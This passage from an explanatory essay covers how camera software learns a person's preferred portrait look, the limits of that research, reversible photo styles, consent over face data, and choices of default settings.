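5. For a new portrait, it scores every version and shows the one with the highest score.

The score has three parts:

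score = G + C + e · h

- **G** is how much people in general should like the version.
- **C** is an adjustment for the user's group.
- **h** is a list of 128 numbers that describes the version.
- **e** is the user's own list of 128 numbers. The software multiplies each number in e by the matching number in h and adds up the results.

A standard formula turns the scores into the probability that the user prefers A to B:

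p = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

Suppose people in general slightly prefer B, so G is 0.8 for A and 1.0 for B. The user's group slightly prefers A, which adds 0.1 to A's score, and her own choices add another 0.4. A then scores 1.3 and B scores 1.0, so p = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.3)) ≈ 0.57. The software would show her A, but the prediction is quite uncertain.

To find e, the software minimises this quantity over the pairs the user has ranked:

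average of −log(p) + β × (sum of the squares of the numbers in e)

Here p is the probability the software gave to the version she preferred. The first term is large when the software gave her choices a low probability. The second keeps e small, so that a few odd choices don't outweigh what the software has learned about other people. The weight β sets the balance between the two.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on people and portraits that it had not trained on:

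| What the software used | Pairs predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| General taste | 71.83% |
| General taste and the right group | 72.83% |
| General taste and a wrong group | 69.92% |
| General taste, the right group and 50 rankings by the user | 72.94% |

Guessing would get 50% of the pairs right. Nearly all the improvement over guessing came from general taste. Adding 50 personal rankings raised accuracy by only 0.11 percentage points, or about four of the 3,600 pairs in the test. Without the safeguards that keep e small, 50 rankings lowered accuracy to 71.85%.

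Individual taste may matter more than this study could show. The study had only 25 volunteers, six of them in the final test, and they ranked the portraits under five aesthetic styles, so the groups may partly reflect those styles. The portraits came from PPR10K, so the volunteers were not judging their own faces, and they could choose only among three professional retouches. The general score was trained on comparisons that treated the experts' versions as better than the originals, so someone who wanted her face left alone had no way to tell the software.

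Other researchers have tried to reduce the number of choices people have to make. In *Efficient Visual Appearance Optimization by Learning from Prior Preferences*, Li, Liao and Holz (2025) asked people to pick the best version from a gallery in each round. When the software used the choices of earlier users with the same goal, such as a "warm" look, people needed an average of 5.86 rounds to reach a result they liked, compared with 9.54 when it didn't. Li and colleagues warn that models of other users may suppress personalization, so their method gradually reduces the influence of those models. For example, the models could have full weight for three rounds and then lose a quarter of it each round, reaching zero in round seven.

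Even many choices show a person's taste at only one point in time. For *Learning Personalized Photographic Style from Pairwise User Preferences* (2026), participants made 90 choices between pairs of pictures in a single session of about 12 minutes. The researchers acknowledge that taste can change over time. Taste can also depend on the subject. For one user, the software learned to darken pictures of buildings and landscapes but brighten pictures of food. According to PaperNotes' summary of the paper, the software did best with 16 choices per user and worse with 32, perhaps because some choices conflicted.

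### Changing one's mind

If taste depends on mood and situation, people need to be able to change a photo's look after taking it. They can do this only if the file still contains enough information. Suppose a style raises lightness by 10 units, up to the maximum of 100. Two highlights on a forehead, at 92 and 96, both become 100. Subtracting 10 later makes both 90, which doesn't restore the difference between them.

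Jon McCormack, who leads Apple's camera software, told PetaPixel that the company dealt with this by moving all tone and colour adjustments later in the processing, which makes them easier to replace. He said Apple also extended its image format to store the data that a style would otherwise compress or shift. The user can then remove the style or switch to another without needing as much storage as a raw file takes. Bhutani considers this the main advantage of Apple's styles.

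Users can edit an Apple Photographic Style later only if the camera saved the photo in the High Efficiency format, according to Apple's *Use latest generation Photographic Styles*. Removing a style probably doesn't undo earlier steps such as noise reduction, so it may not restore freckles the phone has already blurred. Some of Google's Camera Looks affect those earlier steps. The Pixel 11 merges fewer frames to keep natural shadows, and users can't add the missing frames to a finished photo.

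### Whose preference counts?

McCormack says that Photographic Styles let people "be seen the way they choose to be seen" and are about "giving choice back to the photographer". Both can be true in a selfie, because the photographer is also the subject. When someone photographs a friend, the phone applies the photographer's style, and the friend may not know it is on.

The viewer may want something different. A man might like a golden style, his sister might want her cool undertone kept, and their grandmother, who lives abroad, might just want to see what her granddaughter looks like now. Learning more about the man's taste would not resolve these differences.

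The photographer could reasonably decide the mood of the scene, while the person pictured decides about her own skin colour, marks and face shape. If the camera has no record of her wishes, it should keep close to how she looks, since that also serves the viewer. Reversible styles help because the sister could remove the golden look from her own copy, if the app she received it through kept the stored data.

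Enhancement is harder to fit to each person in a group photo, because changing how one person looks also changes how the others look by comparison. Apple's software can already treat skin, hair and background differently, so a camera could in principle give each face its own setting. But suppose two friends have lightness (L*) values of 45 and 60, and only the darker-skinned one wants to be 4 units lighter. The difference between them would shrink from 15 units to 11, and their skin tones would look more alike than they do in life. If both friends wanted this change, the camera could lighten both and keep the difference.

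A camera that recognises some faces may also work better for them than for others. Android Central's *Google Camera may soon focus on people you often take pictures of* quotes app text describing a feature that will focus on the people the owner photographs most when several are in the picture. A parent would probably welcome this. But if the camera also corrects skin colour better for familiar faces, a child's friend visiting for the first time gets the general setting, which still has to work for every skin tone.

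### When leaving a photo alone counts as approval

Software that learns from users' behaviour can wrongly treat an unchanged setting as a preference, and a company can make the same mistake when few users switch a filter off. If the software records everyone who keeps the default as satisfied, and the company trains the next version on those records, the new version will tend to have the same default, whether or not people wanted it.

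Qian's network also learned from photos that the photographer had left unedited, which taught it when to make no change. On a separate set of such photos, it proposed a visible change of exposure in only about 1% of cases. Treating an unedited photo as one that needs no change makes sense for a professional, who had probably looked at each picture and decided to leave it, but a phone owner who leaves a selfie unedited may never have thought about editing it.

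Software can avoid the mistake by learning only from explicit choices. The options should include the current default, unlabelled and in a random position, and a version with little or no enhancement. Choosing takes more of the user's time, which is probably why companies are tempted to use behaviour instead.

### Face data

A camera needs to recognise people before it can apply their individual settings. Google's Frequent Faces keeps face data on the phone and deletes it when the feature is turned off. This protects people from leaks at Google, but the phone's owner decides whether to use the feature, and the friends and children whose face data is stored may not know.

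Google is more explicit about consent for other features. *Set up & manage your face groups*, about a Google feature that sorts photos by person, warns that face models may count as biometric data in some jurisdictions. Google's *Learn about familiar face detection* tells owners of its home security cameras to check local privacy law and, where the law requires it, get a person's permission before saving their face data. A phone that stores friends' faces to improve their skin colour in photos raises a similar question about consent.

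A record of someone's taste can be sensitive too. Wang and colleagues store a user's preferences in only 512 bytes, with no picture of the face, but a record that someone wants lighter skin or a smoother face could embarrass them or help advertisers target them. A company could avoid some of these risks by learning preferences only for the owner's selfies and keeping them on the phone. The camera would then use the general setting for friends, which may suit them less well but doesn't require recognising them.

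### Asking at setup or starting plain

Every method of personalization needs a setting for the first photo. The Pixel 11 asks the owner to choose a look when she first opens the camera, according to Bhatia. The iPhone 16 uses the Standard style until the owner goes to the settings to choose a default.

Asking reaches people who would never open a settings menu. Suppose 80 of the 100 users in the example answer and get what they want, while the other 20, who have the same mix of tastes, skip the question and keep the initial setting:

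| Initial setting | Without a question | With a question |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 60 people get less lightening than they want | 12 people do |
| Lightness raised by 4 units | 40 people get more lightening than they want | 8 people do |

Asking the question removes four fifths of the errors in both rows. Starting with raised lightness leaves fewer people with the wrong setting, but starting with no change is still better because it lightens nobody who didn't ask for it.

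The example assumes more careful answers than people are likely to give. Someone setting up a new phone wants to finish and has no pictures from it to judge by. She may pick a look for its name or sample photo, or keep whatever the phone has preselected, as research on defaults would predict. Apple requires at least four photos before the owner can choose a default style, probably so that she can compare styles on her own pictures. The drawback is that only owners who look for Apple's question see it.

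A camera could combine the two by starting plain and asking once the owner has taken a few selfies in different light.
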